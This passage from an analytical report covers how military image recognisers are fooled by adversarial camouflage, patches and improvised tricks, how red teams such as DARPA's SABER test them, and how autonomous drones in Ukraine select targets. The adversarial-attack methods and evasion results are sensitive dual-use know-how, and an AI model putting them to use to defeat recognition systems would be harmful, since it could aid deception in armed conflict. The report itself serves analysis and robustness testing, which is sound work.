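Eight misses in eight attempts give only a rough estimate of how often the detector would fail. A detector that caught 31% of such approaches would still miss eight in a row about one time in 20, and since at least four of the Marines worked in pairs, there were fewer than eight independent attempts. However, the detector processed many images of each Marine. If it had even a 1% chance of detecting a Marine in each image, independently of the others, it would almost certainly have done so at least once in 1,000 images, so the misses were probably systematic rather than bad luck.

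Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and detectors have improved further since then. He expects the underlying problem to last, because opponents can keep changing their behaviour.

### Computed patterns on frigates

Ordinary training keeps the images fixed and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. An adversarial pattern comes from the reverse procedure, in which software keeps the weights fixed and adjusts part of the image to increase the loss. In its general form, the software looks for

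$$\max_{\delta \in S}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big),$$

where $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct class, $f_\theta$ the network with weights $\theta$, $L$ the loss and $\delta$ the change to the image. The set $S$ contains the changes that the tester allows, such as new paint on one part of a ship.

The result is a manipulated cue that need not resemble anything in the training data or mean anything to a human observer. Armed forces are interested in using such patterns to test their own recognisers and to camouflage themselves against other people's. *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021) summarises an inquiry to a US defence information centre from someone who wanted to do both.

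The Norwegian Defence Research Establishment has tested computed camouflage on photographs of ships. In *Adversarial camouflage for naval vessels*, Aurdal, Løkken and colleagues (2019) trained one network to tell military vessels from civilian ones, then trained a second network to generate patterns that made the first one fail. The researchers added the patterns to the photographs digitally rather than painting them on ships. The patterns were very effective against the network they were made for.

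Whoever camouflages a ship rarely knows which network will be used to identify it, so the pattern also has to work on networks it was not made for. Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, tested this with seven versions of ResNet, a widely used image network. Four of them, with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers, were trained on 3,600 photographs to distinguish frigates from cruise ships. The other three, with 18, 34 and 50 layers, were trained on 93,000 photographs to distinguish military from civilian vessels of many types. Each network made at most three errors on 191 ordinary test images (at least 98.4% accuracy).

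The researchers also tested whether covering part of a frigate was enough to cause an error. They pasted a checkerboard or a piece of a cruise ship onto the same area of each frigate, and all the networks still confidently classified the frigates as military. They then tried the computed patterns on photographs of six frigates.

| Network the pattern was made for | Network tested | Frigates classified as civilian |
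|---|---|---|
| Frigate or cruise ship, 18 layers | The same network | 5 of 6 |
| Frigate or cruise ship, 18 layers | Frigate or cruise ship, 34 layers | 1 of 6 |
| Frigate or cruise ship, 18 layers | All three military or civilian networks | 0 of 6 |
| Military or civilian, 18 layers | Frigate or cruise ship, 18 layers | 1 of 6 |
| All four frigate or cruise ship networks | Each of the same four | At least 2 of 6 |

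The pattern in the first row reduced accuracy on the six frigates from 100% to 17%, but it had no effect on the networks trained on the larger and more varied set. The broader training data may have protected them. However, the reverse test also fooled a network on only one image in six, and one 50-layer network was unexpectedly easy to fool. Løkken and colleagues call these results inconclusive.

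Six photographs are also a very small sample. A pattern that fooled a network on 39% of all frigates would still fail on all six about one time in 20. The paper shows the same six as examples of the 500 frigate photographs used to train the pattern generators, so the test may have reused training photographs.

The last row of the table comes from an attempt to fool several networks with one pattern. The researchers tried to bring each network's confidence that the ship was military below 25%. All four networks made mistakes, but each still classified at least one frigate as military. The researchers tested this pattern only on the networks used to make it, so the result doesn't show whether it would work on others.

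In *Robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels*, the Norwegian group (Løkken, Brattli and colleagues, 2020) also found that the more they degraded a pattern, the less it fooled the classifier. Losing contrast or resolution weakened the patterns more than added noise and clutter did. This is a serious weakness at sea, where haze reduces contrast and distance reduces resolution. Initial results suggest that including such degradation in the generator's training may make the patterns more robust.

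### Aircraft from above, and the step to printed patterns

In *Adversarial Patch Camouflage against Aerial Detection* (2020), Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues at the Dutch institute TNO and its partners placed computed patches on aircraft in satellite and Google Earth images. Any patch hides part of an aircraft, so they compared each one with a random-noise patch of the same size. They counted whatever the detector found in the unaltered images as correct, so the average precision for those images is 100% by definition.

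With a small patch on the aircraft, average precision was 94.0% for noise and 37.8% for the computed pattern. A larger patch reduced these figures to 52.3% and 5.6%, but about half of its effect came from covering the aircraft. Patches beside the aircraft had much less effect (99.0% for noise and 83.3% for the pattern). When the researchers shrank a pattern made for the larger size, it lowered average precision by 23.6 points more than noise did, compared with 47 points at its original size.

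Adhikari and colleagues had not tested a printed patch on a real aircraft, though they expected a similar effect. Du and colleagues tested a printed patch against a detector for aerial images. According to *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision* (2022), it reduced the detector's objectness score, its confidence that an object is present, by 25% to 85%. A 25% reduction might make no practical difference. With a detection threshold of 0.5, an object that scored 0.8 would fall to 0.6 and still be detected, while an 85% reduction would lower its score to 0.12 and hide it.

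An attack can be tested on realistic images without being tested physically. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes many earlier attacks as impractical and sets stricter limits on how camouflage may change a vehicle, but it evaluates the results on synthetic images.

Much larger effects are possible when the attacker can alter the image itself. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024), in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, added a barely visible pattern to whole video frames showing seven military and two civilian vehicles. A pattern made with vehicles at 1,500 metres reduced the detector's mean average precision by a median of more than 95% at the other distances. A pattern made with two of the vehicles had an equally large effect on the other seven. The attack requires full knowledge of the network and access to its video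 input, and the researchers call it a worst case. The results don't show whether paint on a vehicle would work.

A patch can also reveal the object it is meant to hide. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, made 24 patches for buses, cars, lorries and vans in drone images, and trained a second detector to find the patches. Both detectors were scored by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with missed objects and false alarms. The vehicle detector scored 0.55 on unaltered images and an average of 0.38 when the vehicles carried patches. The patch detector averaged 0.68, and it found 19 of the 24 patches more reliably than the vehicle detector found uncovered vehicles.

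However, the patch detector had trained on only ten of the patches, and it scored 0.12 and 0.13 on two of the others. Van Etten suggests that these two looked too different from the training examples. The study doesn't establish how many kinds of patch a detector would need to train on to be reliable. Its patches were also digital, so the scores don't show how well either detector would work on printed ones.

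### What people find and what software finds

The Marines evaded the detector in one day using a box and a tree, without access to the network. Their methods had already been shown to work at real distances and in front of the real sensor. They also did things the engineers had not planned for. A search over uniform patterns would not have found somersaulting, because the set $S$ in the formula would have contained only patterns.

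A human test depends heavily on who takes part. If one Marine in 20 would think of a particular trick, there is only a 34% chance that at least one of eight Marines choosing independently will try it, and it takes about 60 Marines to reach 95%. An opposing army has far more people and more than a day to experiment. The testers may also stop looking once they've found something that works. On the seventh day, they had no reason to find out how much of a person the box had to cover, or at what distance a crawling Marine became visible.

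Software can repeat a search on thousands of images and measure how accuracy falls as the allowed change grows. Testers can use the results to compare two recognisers or check whether a new version is better than the last. A thorough search with full access to a network that finds no error within $S$ is also better evidence of robustness than eight Marines failing to find one, although a search can miss errors.

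DARPA has described laboratory results as an upper bound on how effective attacks will be in practice. This is reasonable for a particular kind of attack, since printing, glare, distance and viewing angle tend to weaken a pattern, but it doesn't apply to a recogniser's overall vulnerability. A detector that withstood every computed pattern might still miss a person under a box. Improvised methods are also used in war. According to a US official quoted by RFE/RL, the tyres placed on the wings of Russian aircraft make it difficult for many vision models to identify a plane.

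The two methods work best in sequence. People could first find the kinds of behaviour that matter, such as rolling, crawling or hiding behind an object. Engineers could then stage each kind at several distances and in different light, often enough to estimate a detection rate. They could also use ordinary scenes to count false alarms. Software could search for the worst combination of distance, angle and light.

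Engineers should keep some of the tricks out of the training data. If they train the detector on every trick the Marines used, a second test with the same tricks measures only whether it has learned those. Training on somersaults and boxes and keeping the fir tree for the test would give some idea of how the detector copes with something new, though a very rough one, because only three disguises are known.

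### Adversarial training and its limits

Adversarial training uses the search for errors as part of training. For each image, software looks for the allowed change that does the most damage, and the training algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i \in S}\; L\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\big).$$

The network changes after each adjustment, so the search starts again. Adversarial training creates a harder version of every image, whereas group DRO, which concentrates on the worst group, chooses among groups of existing images.

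The red armband shows how this can remove a shortcut. If the software were allowed to add or remove red on any sleeve, it would take the armband off every fighter and put one on everybody else, so the colour rule would be wrong on all 10,000 images. As with equal group weights, colour would no longer help to predict the class, so training would favour equipment. Nobody would have to collect new images of fighters without armbands.

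Training a network in this way protects it only against the kinds of changes the software was allowed to make. The network has no particular protection against a rifle hidden under a coat, because the training images never included one. Somersaulting is even harder to include, because it changes the whole outline of the body and can't be written as a small change to an image of someone walking. The engineers would have to film or simulate it.

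Including more changes slows training. If the software takes ten steps to find the worst version of an image, and each step takes about as much computation as an ordinary update, training takes roughly 11 times as long. Accuracy on unaltered images usually falls too, because the network stops using cues that are useful but easy to change, such as the armband. If the allowed changes are so large that they hide the target completely, there is no correct answer left to learn.

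An opponent can also search for new patterns that fool the retrained network. A tester who uses only the old patterns may conclude that the network is robust when it has only learned to ignore those patterns. For instance, the ship experiments would be a poor test of a network trained on the same three patterns. The tester needs to repeat this search against the new network, and preferably try other changes that were not in the training set.

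### DARPA's GARD and SABER programmes

DARPA (2019) announced the programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) because existing defences protected against specific attacks that researchers had defined in advance. GARD was to develop a theory of why machine learning systems are vulnerable, defences against broad categories of attack, and more realistic ways to test those defences.

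The public results are mainly tools for other researchers. DARPA's *GARD* page lists a virtual test platform called Armory, a library of attacks and defences called the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, and APRICOT, a dataset for studying how well physical patches fool object detectors. It also offers training material, including "test dummies" that show common approaches to building a defence. A basic problem in this field is that a defence can look strong because its developers tested it against weak attacks. Shared tools help with this, and DARPA (2021) describes Armory as a way to check whether a defence gives repeatable results across a range of attacks.

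DefenseScoop (2024) reported that GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year and that some of its tools had gone to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. DARPA official Matt Turek said the programme had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both physical attacks and noise patterns. His assessment did not include an error rate for any military recogniser.

It is still unclear whether such attacks work on complete systems in the field. In 2025 DARPA started Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) to build a red team, a group that plays the opponent. DARPA acknowledges on its *SABER* page that nobody has demonstrated these attacks in practice in operational settings and that the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

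DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, describes two exercises. In one, the red team tries to slow an autonomous ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the other, it tries to make drones fail at missions such as reconnaissance or strikes. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four experiments. The first experiment uses only existing techniques, which provides a baseline for judging the new ones.

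The red team gets no passwords or network weights in advance, so it starts with much less than van Lier and colleagues had. It must also deal with changing light, weather and movement. DARPA will consider an attack's cost and preparation time as well as its effect. An attack that works on 90% of images but takes a month to prepare may be less of a threat than one that works on 40% and takes an hour.

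SABER targets more than the model. Nathaniel Bastian, who manages the programme, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had focused too much on the model. An opponent might also interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data links or the process that supplies training data. The Marines' test was similar because the whole system had to notice them.

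These measures may not separate recognition errors from other effects of an attack. A ground vehicle may slow down because it has mistaken a bush for a person or because someone has disrupted its sensors. Mission results show how much harm an attack does, but to estimate the rate of recognition errors, the red team would have to record what the system saw and which class it assigned at each point.

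SABER's page lists no results so far. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month programme, with proposals due in May 2025. With the four months of planning that Bastian described, the ground exercise could have ended in June 2026 at the earliest, and the drone exercise can't end before March 2027.

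## Drones, decoys and markings in Ukraine

It can be hard to establish whether a recogniser made an error in a real strike, because investigators may have only wreckage to examine. In a planned exercise, testers can record the sensor data and how the system classified each object.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya, a mass-produced fixed-wing attack drone, killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The New York Times published an investigation in August, based on the findings of Ukrainian drone experts, military officials and forensic investigators. According to Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026), they believe an operator programs this kind of drone to fly to a place such as a petrol station, where it picks its own final target. Its software had reportedly learned to recognise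 objects such as propane tanks.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that the drone didn't reach its target. It failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

The known cause of these deaths is therefore a collision. The case shows that software trained to recognise a narrow list of objects was used over a city, but it doesn't prove a misidentification. The software may have correctly identified a propane tank and steered straight at it with a building in the way. It may have mistaken something on the building for a tank, or it may not have picked a target yet. To find out, investigators would need the last camera images and a record of what the software had marked in them. The published accounts mention no such recording.

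The attack might have killed people that day even if the recogniser had made no errors. Identifying a propane tank at a petrol station as a propane tank would have been correct, and the operators had decided before launch to attack such tanks.

Kateryna Bondar of the think tank CSIS called this the first documented case of a Russian drone killing civilians with fully autonomous targeting. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* mentions civilian casualties from another drone, the V2U, which it describes as likely to be fully autonomous. However, casualties can include people who were only injured.

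### What investigators read and what they inferred

Ukrainian officials said the drone's onboard computer was unencrypted. Experts could therefore examine the terrain images it used for navigation and code showing which kinds of object it had learned to recognise and attack. This is the most direct evidence about the drone's target recognition system.

The claim that no human was in control began as an inference. The recovered drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and none of the roughly six drones in the group was transmitting. This is strong evidence that they weren't under remote control, but it doesn't show that software selected the target, because a drone without a radio could also fly to a fixed point and explode there. The list of object classes makes selection by onboard software much more likely.

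The sources are less clear about which drone the evidence came from. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered unencrypted modules both from this attack and from intact test drones. The Insider mentions minicomputers in the wreckage of other drones, and Meduza points out that the New York Times article doesn't show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians. Mediafax's *Dezvăluire. Rușii folosesc drone complet autonome, invizibile pentru detectoare și interferențele electromagnetice* describes a recovered Molniya with a different onboard computer, so the software may also differ between drones.

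The intended target is also an inference. International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* says only that it was "most likely" propane tanks. None of these accounts lists all the classes or gives an error rate.

### A short list of objects

Three days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, had warned that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia on a large scale, as Levytska (2026), in *Russia begins mass deployment of autonomous AI-equipped drones in Zaporizhzhia*, reported. He said in NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026) that they usually run YOLOv5, a widely available object detector. YOLOv5 proposes boxes in the image and gives each one a score for every class it knows:

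$$\text{score} = P(\text{object in box}) \times P(\text{class}\mid\text{object}).$$

A box with values of 0.9 and 0.8 for "propane tank" scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), and the software ignores boxes that score below a chosen threshold. This kind of detector can therefore return no detections, unlike Shaya's networks, which assigned every image to one of 40 vehicles.

A detector treats anything outside its list of object classes as background. If the list doesn't include people, a crowd next to a propane tank has no direct effect on the decision to attack. The detector may also mistake an object for a listed class it resembles. For example, a water tank may get a high score for "propane tank" if the training data contained few water tanks.

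The operator makes the recogniser's task much easier by choosing where to send the drone. As an invented example, suppose a detector finds 90% of propane tanks and also flags 5% of similarly shaped objects. Around a petrol station with two propane tanks and 20 similar objects, it would flag on average 1.8 tanks and one other object, a precision of 64%. In a whole district with ten tanks and 2,000 similar objects, it would flag on average nine tanks and 100 other objects, a precision of 8%. Whatever the exact rates, the same detector would be less precise when searching a larger area with a smaller share of real targets.

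Some classes also have fewer lookalikes. Few civilian objects look like a howitzer, for example. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* calls it "very achievable" to recognise armoured vehicles and howitzers with the V2U's hardware, but is more cautious about the drone's abilities in general.

### Sheeting, tyres, inflatables and paint

Zaporizhzhia has put up about 240 miles of anti-drone netting and placed plastic sheeting around propane tanks. Tom's Hardware reports that the sheeting stands at odd angles "to throw off image recognition". It could do this by breaking up or partly hiding a tank's long, rounded outline.

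Nobody has published a measurement of the effect, but Ukraine may be able to measure it. A detector that works without a radio link must carry its trained weights, so an intact, unencrypted module should contain the network. Engineers could run it on photographs of tanks with sheeting at odd angles, with the same amount of sheeting laid flat, and with no sheeting. The flat sheeting would show how much of the effect comes from covering the tank alone, as the noise patches did for aircraft in Adhikari and colleagues' experiments.

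Any advantage could be temporary, because Russia could add sheeted tanks to its training data, as Stein and colleagues did with camouflaged vehicles. If sheeting appeared only around tanks, a retrained detector might even learn it as a shortcut and find sheeted tanks more easily than unsheeted ones. Putting sheeting around worthless objects as well would make it a poor cue again.

The tyres that Russia lays on the wings of its bombers may work in a similar way, by breaking up the aircraft's outline and surface. The US official's remark to RFE/RL suggests that someone had tested them against vision models, but the official gave no detection rates. The tyres may also have been meant to protect the wings from small explosives.

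Unlike coverings, which hide real targets, decoys add false ones. They include wooden replicas, and inflatable tanks and launchers that are easier to move than wooden ones. In 2022 the Washington Post reported a Ukrainian official's claim that wooden replicas of HIMARS rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The missiles are evidence that the replicas deceived the Russian military. However, drone crews had spotted the replicas and passed on their positions, so the count reflects human decisions rather than the error rate of an automatic recognition system.

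Russia has also painted silhouettes of ships on quaysides. Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2024 that this was probably meant to confuse drone operators. This inference about the purpose again concerns human observers.

| Measure | Possible effect on a recogniser | Evidence of that effect |
|---|---|---|
| Sheeting around propane tanks | Hides or breaks up the outline | Purpose reported, effect not measured |
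| Tyres on bombers | Changes the outline and surface | An official's claim, without figures |
| Inflatable and wooden decoys | Adds objects with the right shape | Reported missile strikes, with people choosing the targets |
| Painted silhouettes | Adds an outline that looks right from above | Purpose inferred, effect not measured |

The remedies for shortcuts don't protect against a good decoy. A network that ignores the background and relies entirely on a launcher's shape, as its developer intended, can still be fooled by a replica with the same shape. Telling them apart requires another cue, such as heat, movement or tracks in the mud, some of which decoy makers can also imitate. Painted silhouettes are easier to expose because they are flat, which software could detect by comparing two images taken from different angles.

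A system that ranks its targets may be particularly vulnerable to decoys. Suppose it multiplies the military value of a class by the detector's confidence. A replica launcher with a value of 10 and a confidence of 0.6 would score 6, while a real lorry with a value of 3 and a confidence of 0.95 would score 2.85. The drone would attack the replica even though its confidence score was much lower.

### Armbands, tape and painted letters

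Both armies mark their soldiers with coloured armbands or tape. Ukrainian soldiers have often worn yellow, blue or green, and Russian soldiers white or red. Russia painted letters such as Z and V on its vehicles from the start of the full-scale invasion. These markings exist because the two sides are otherwise hard to tell apart. They use many of the same Soviet-designed tanks and armoured vehicles, each has captured vehicles from the other, and their camouflage uniforms look similar from a few hundred metres away, especially when muddy.

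In footage from a single week and sector, the markings could indicate the correct side almost perfectly, so a network trained to tell the two sides apart would probably rely on them, as in the hypothetical armband example.

Units change their markings, partly because the enemy learns them. Ukrainian vehicles carried white crosses during the Kharkiv offensive of September 2022 and white triangles when they entered Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. A network trained on the crosses would have learned nothing about the triangles. It might also have linked any white marking to Ukrainian vehicles, even though Russian vehicles carried white letters.

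Anyone with tape can copy a tape marking. Soldiers might do so to get close to an enemy position, and civilians may do so for safety. In Bucha, near Kyiv, civilians wore white armbands under Russian occupation in March 2022 to show that they were not a threat. A recogniser that had learned to associate white armbands with Russian soldiers would have labelled them as soldiers. There is no public evidence that either army has fielded a recogniser that relies on armbands, so these examples illustrate unreliable cues, not recorded recognition errors. The law treats uniforms and protective emblems differently from improvised tape.

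Frequent retraining would help only if it kept up with changes in the tape. Channel 24's *Шведський стартап розробив малу ШІ-модель для автономного розпізнавання й атаки цілей дронами* relays a claim that the Swedish company Scaleout can use new sensor data to adapt a model from desert to city within a day. If units changed tape every two weeks, the recogniser would be out of date about 7% of the time if updating took a day, and half the time if it took a week. Collecting and labelling images of the new tape would add to the delay.

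Leaving the markings out is safer, but there may then be no visible way to tell the sides apart. If 40% of the T-72 tanks in an area belong to Ukraine and the two sides' tanks look identical, a Ukrainian drone that treats every T-72 as Russian will be wrong 40% of the time. The software could instead report only "T-72" and let an operator who knows where friendly units are decide whose tank it is.

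Some drones in this war do seem to use painted markings for another purpose. According to CSIS, visual markings help Russia's V2U drones coordinate as a group. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) reports that they fly in groups of two to about six. A Ukrainian interceptor could carry the same markings, but whether that would confuse a V2U is unknown.

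### Footage from the front

Ukraine has an unusual amount of material for training target-recognition systems. OCHI, a system that collects video from front-line drone crews, had gathered 2 million hours by late 2024, its founder told Reuters. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, companies collect footage through their own battlefield operations or take it from social media. The military can also select relevant data from the defence ministry's larger collection and let companies train on it in a protected environment, so that it stays under military control.

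The models are small enough to run on cheap onboard chips, so they are also quick to retrain. To train a detector on video, people or software have to draw boxes around the objects in individual frames and label each one by class. Software can speed this up by proposing boxes, but if nobody corrects its mistakes, they become part of the next training set. A decoy labeled "launcher" would then train the new model to attack decoys.

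The amount of footage is a poor guide to its coverage. No public breakdown shows how many frames contain snow, civilians or camouflaged vehicles, but the way crews collect the footage suggests some gaps. Crews film where they fight, and they follow objects that already look like targets. Clips on social media are probably even more selective, since units have more reason to post a successful strike than an empty field or a vehicle they missed. The footage therefore probably contains too many visible military targets, too few well-hidden ones and too few civilian objects that resemble targets.

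An invented example shows how such selection can mislead a developer. Of 1,000 vehicles near the front, 200 are in the open and 800 are camouflaged. Crews find and film 180 of the exposed vehicles but only 120 of the camouflaged ones. A detector trained on this footage finds 90% of exposed vehicles and 30% of camouflaged ones.

| Test | Share in the open | Share camouflaged | Vehicles found |
|---|---|---|---|
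| Held-out footage | 60% | 40% | 66% |
| All vehicles near the front | 20% | 80% | 42% |

The true figure could be lower still, because the camouflaged vehicles that crews filmed were probably the easier ones to see. Collecting another million hours in the same way would not correct the proportions. The military could instead film its own camouflaged vehicles, whose positions it knows, and label them even when nobody can see them in the image. Filming civilian vehicles at the same sites would help measure false alarms. Russia may have its own source of combat data. Beskrestnov says in Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* that Russia used V2U drones to train its neural network.

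### Why developers keep an operator

Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets, not more", because they are camouflaged. He was interviewed for the Air Force Times article on the Minab school strike. His figure is a developer's estimate about missed targets and doesn't show how often the software flags the wrong object. The article presents Maven's 60% accuracy as confirmation, but that figure comes from a different system on different imagery.

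Matviyuk's company always has an operator command the final strike "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said that it also leaves this decision to a person. Matviyuk still considers automatic targeting effective in large offensives, where targets are not camouflaged, and his company is developing more autonomous functions.

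An operator can use information that isn't in the detector's list of classes, such as a report that a friendly unit has just moved or the sight of a family beside a lorry. The operator can also make mistakes, especially over a poor video link. The companies gave no comparison of error rates with and without an operator.

The companies' policy doesn't cover everything Ukraine does. Mykhailo Fedorov, the former defence minister, told the New York Times that Ukraine had tested its own fully autonomous system on fuel storage and military equipment in occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that Ukrainian quadcopters killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

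### The argument from jamming

The main military argument for letting drones choose their own targets is that jamming can cut an operator's radio link, blocking the video to the operator or the commands to the drone. A drone that navigates by camera and chooses its own target needs neither. Beskrestnov told NV that Ukrainian electronic warfare can't do anything against the autonomous Molniyas. These drones also give off no control signal that might warn people on the ground.

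The strength of the argument depends on how often the link fails and how good the recogniser is. Suppose that when the link survives, an operator hits the right target with 80% of drones and a wrong object with 5%, while a drone without a link hits nothing. Suppose also that onboard selection hits the right target with 40% of drones and a wrong object with 10%, with or without jamming.

| Links that survive, out of 100 drones | Operator: targets hit | Operator: wrong objects hit | Onboard: targets hit | Onboard: wrong objects hit |
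|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 5 | 40 | 10 |
| 20 | 16 | 1 | 40 | 10 |

With these invented figures, onboard selection hits more targets than the operators do once fewer than half the links survive. Under heavy jamming, it hits two and a half times as many targets but ten times as many wrong objects. An army that counts only destroyed targets would choose onboard selection, but one that also considers wrong strikes would need both error rates, and public reports from Ukraine include neither.

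A demonstration in Sweden in January 2026 showed that the necessary functions fit on a small drone. BAE Systems Bofors is developing the Affordable Loitering Modular Ammunition (ALMA), a cheap loitering munition (a drone that searches for a target before attacking), with onboard AI from Scaleout. According to TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, the drone found several objects on a snowy test range, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and dropped an explosive on it. The search took about 200 seconds and the whole mission under 320, according to Tom's Hardware's *Autonomous NATO strike drone uses Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano*.

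People set the parameters, pressed a button to start the mission and kept a pilot on standby. The drone needed no communication to complete the mission, but TechRadar reports that it had a continuous connection. The demonstration therefore shows that the drone could complete the mission without commands, but does not show that it could withstand jamming. One successful strike also gives almost no information about the error rate, because a recogniser that picked the wrong target 30% of the time would still pass a single trial 70% of the time.

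Scaleout gives more technical detail about a separate test at Karlskoga in Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026). At −18 °C, a drone with a small YOLO detector searched for a missile launcher, a command vehicle and a radar vehicle. It estimated the distance to each object from a single camera, which requires knowing the object's real size:

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h},$$

where $Z$ is the distance, $f$ the camera's focal length in pixels, $H$ the real height of the object and $h$ its height in the image. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a vehicle 3 metres high that takes up 10 pixels is 300 metres away. If the detector has mistaken a car 1.5 metres high for that vehicle, the true distance is 150 metres, so the wrong class also produces the wrong position.

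The system averages its position estimates over many frames and gives confident detections more weight. Scaleout reports that the average came within 1 to 2 metres of the target. Averaging reduces random errors but doesn't correct a shortcut that produces the same wrong class in every frame. The post gives no rate of recognition errors and mentions no decoys or civilian vehicles. It reports that heavy fog made detection harder, and that an unchanged model will perform worse over time as camouflage or new target classes appear.

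Scaleout's remedy is to let each ground station train on local data and share only the resulting model changes, so that one battalion's experience with a new kind of camouflage helps the others. Jamming also interrupts this sharing. Scaleout's founder says in TechRadar's *Resilience comes from designing for disconnection, not assuming more connectivity* that a disconnected node continues with its last approved model. Units under prolonged jamming have the strongest case for onboard target selection, but may therefore also have the most outdated recognisers.

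Drones can also cope with jamming without selecting their own targets. Both armies fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't interrupt, although the cable limits their range. Alternatively, the operator can choose the target while the link still works and leave only the last part of the flight to software. The Decoder describes a chip from the US company Auterion that does this, with a hit rate of 100% in tests. That figure measures how well the drone follows a target that a person has picked, not whether software could have picked it.

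The range of such systems is growing. CSIS reports that onboard recognition can lock on to targets up to 2 km away. At 20 metres per second, the approximate speed in Scaleout's test, a drone takes 100 seconds to cover that distance. If jamming cuts the link just after lock-on, the operator can't call off the strike, even if a civilian car then pulls up beside the target.

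## Recognising people: uniforms, civilians and the red cross emblem

Under the law of war, soldiers may attack an enemy fighter who is advancing with a rifle, but not once he has dropped it and put his hands up. His uniform and armband are the same in both cases. An ATR system that labelled him "enemy fighter" both times would classify him correctly, but the label would be a poor guide to whether anyone may shoot him.

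### What the law protects

The main rules are in the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and in Additional Protocol I of 1977, which deals mainly with wars between states. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts many of its rules as customary law.

Article 41 of the protocol protects anyone who is *hors de combat* (out of the fight). A person is *hors de combat* if they are in the enemy's hands, clearly express an intention to surrender, or can't defend themselves because they are unconscious, wounded or sick. They lose the protection if they commit a hostile act or try to escape. The protection also applies when the attacker didn't recognise that a person was out of the fight but should have in the circumstances.

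Article 51 protects civilians "unless and for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities". A civilian in jeans who is shooting at soldiers is therefore a lawful target while doing so. If there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to presume that they are.

Military medics usually wear the same uniform as other soldiers. The First Geneva Convention protects them and requires them to wear an armlet on the left arm showing a protective emblem, such as a red cross or red crescent on white. Medics may carry weapons to defend themselves and their patients. The emblem only makes the protection visible, so a medic who has lost the armlet is still protected.

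| Person | Visible sign | Lawful target? |
|---|---|---|
| Soldier advancing | Enemy uniform | Yes |
| Soldier surrendering | Enemy uniform | No |
| Soldier lying unconscious | Enemy uniform | No |
| Medic | Enemy uniform, red cross | No |
| Medic who has lost the armlet | Enemy uniform | No |
| Civilian shooting at soldiers | None | Yes, while doing so |
| Civilian in a red jacket | Red cloth | No |

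Suppose a drone films 40 enemy soldiers after a failed assault. Ten are incapacitated and another four are surrendering, which leaves 26 lawful targets. A perfect uniform recogniser would flag all 40. Its precision would be 100% for uniforms but only 65% for lawful targets, and better training on uniforms could not raise the 65%.

The law also restricts who may display a sign. Article 39 prohibits wearing the enemy's uniform or insignia during an attack, or to shield or assist military operations. It is less clear whether this covers improvised tape, like the armbands in Ukraine. Article 37 prohibits perfidy, which means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by abusing their trust in the law's protection, for instance by pretending to surrender or to be a civilian. Article 38 prohibits improper use of the red cross, such as painting it on a rocket launcher, even if nobody is hurt. Camouflage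 and decoys, such as a wooden rocket launcher, are lawful ruses.

These rules should make a red cross a more reliable cue than a strip of tape, though some people will break them. If a developer trained a recogniser to ignore the emblem to guard against misuse, and two of every 100 vehicles with red crosses carried weapons, the recogniser would expose 98 protected vehicles to attack in order to catch two.

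### How a network trained on red armbands would classify a medic

In the invented armband collection, 4,750 fighters and 100 other people wore red, and there were no medics. A network that had learned "red on the sleeve means fighter" would probably classify a medic with a red cross as a fighter, with confidence close to 0.98. If it had instead learned to look for a red band all the way round the sleeve, it might not react to the cross at all. A held-out test would not show which rule it had learned.

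Adding a few medics to the collection would not solve the problem. With 200 images of medics labelled as non-fighters, 4,750 of the 5,050 people in red would still be fighters, so a network that used only colour would still label every medic a fighter, with a confidence of 0.94. The developer would have to treat medics as a separate group. If fighters in red, other people in red and medics were weighted equally, fighters would make up only a third of the weight among people in red, and "fighter" would no longer be the more likely label based on colour alone.

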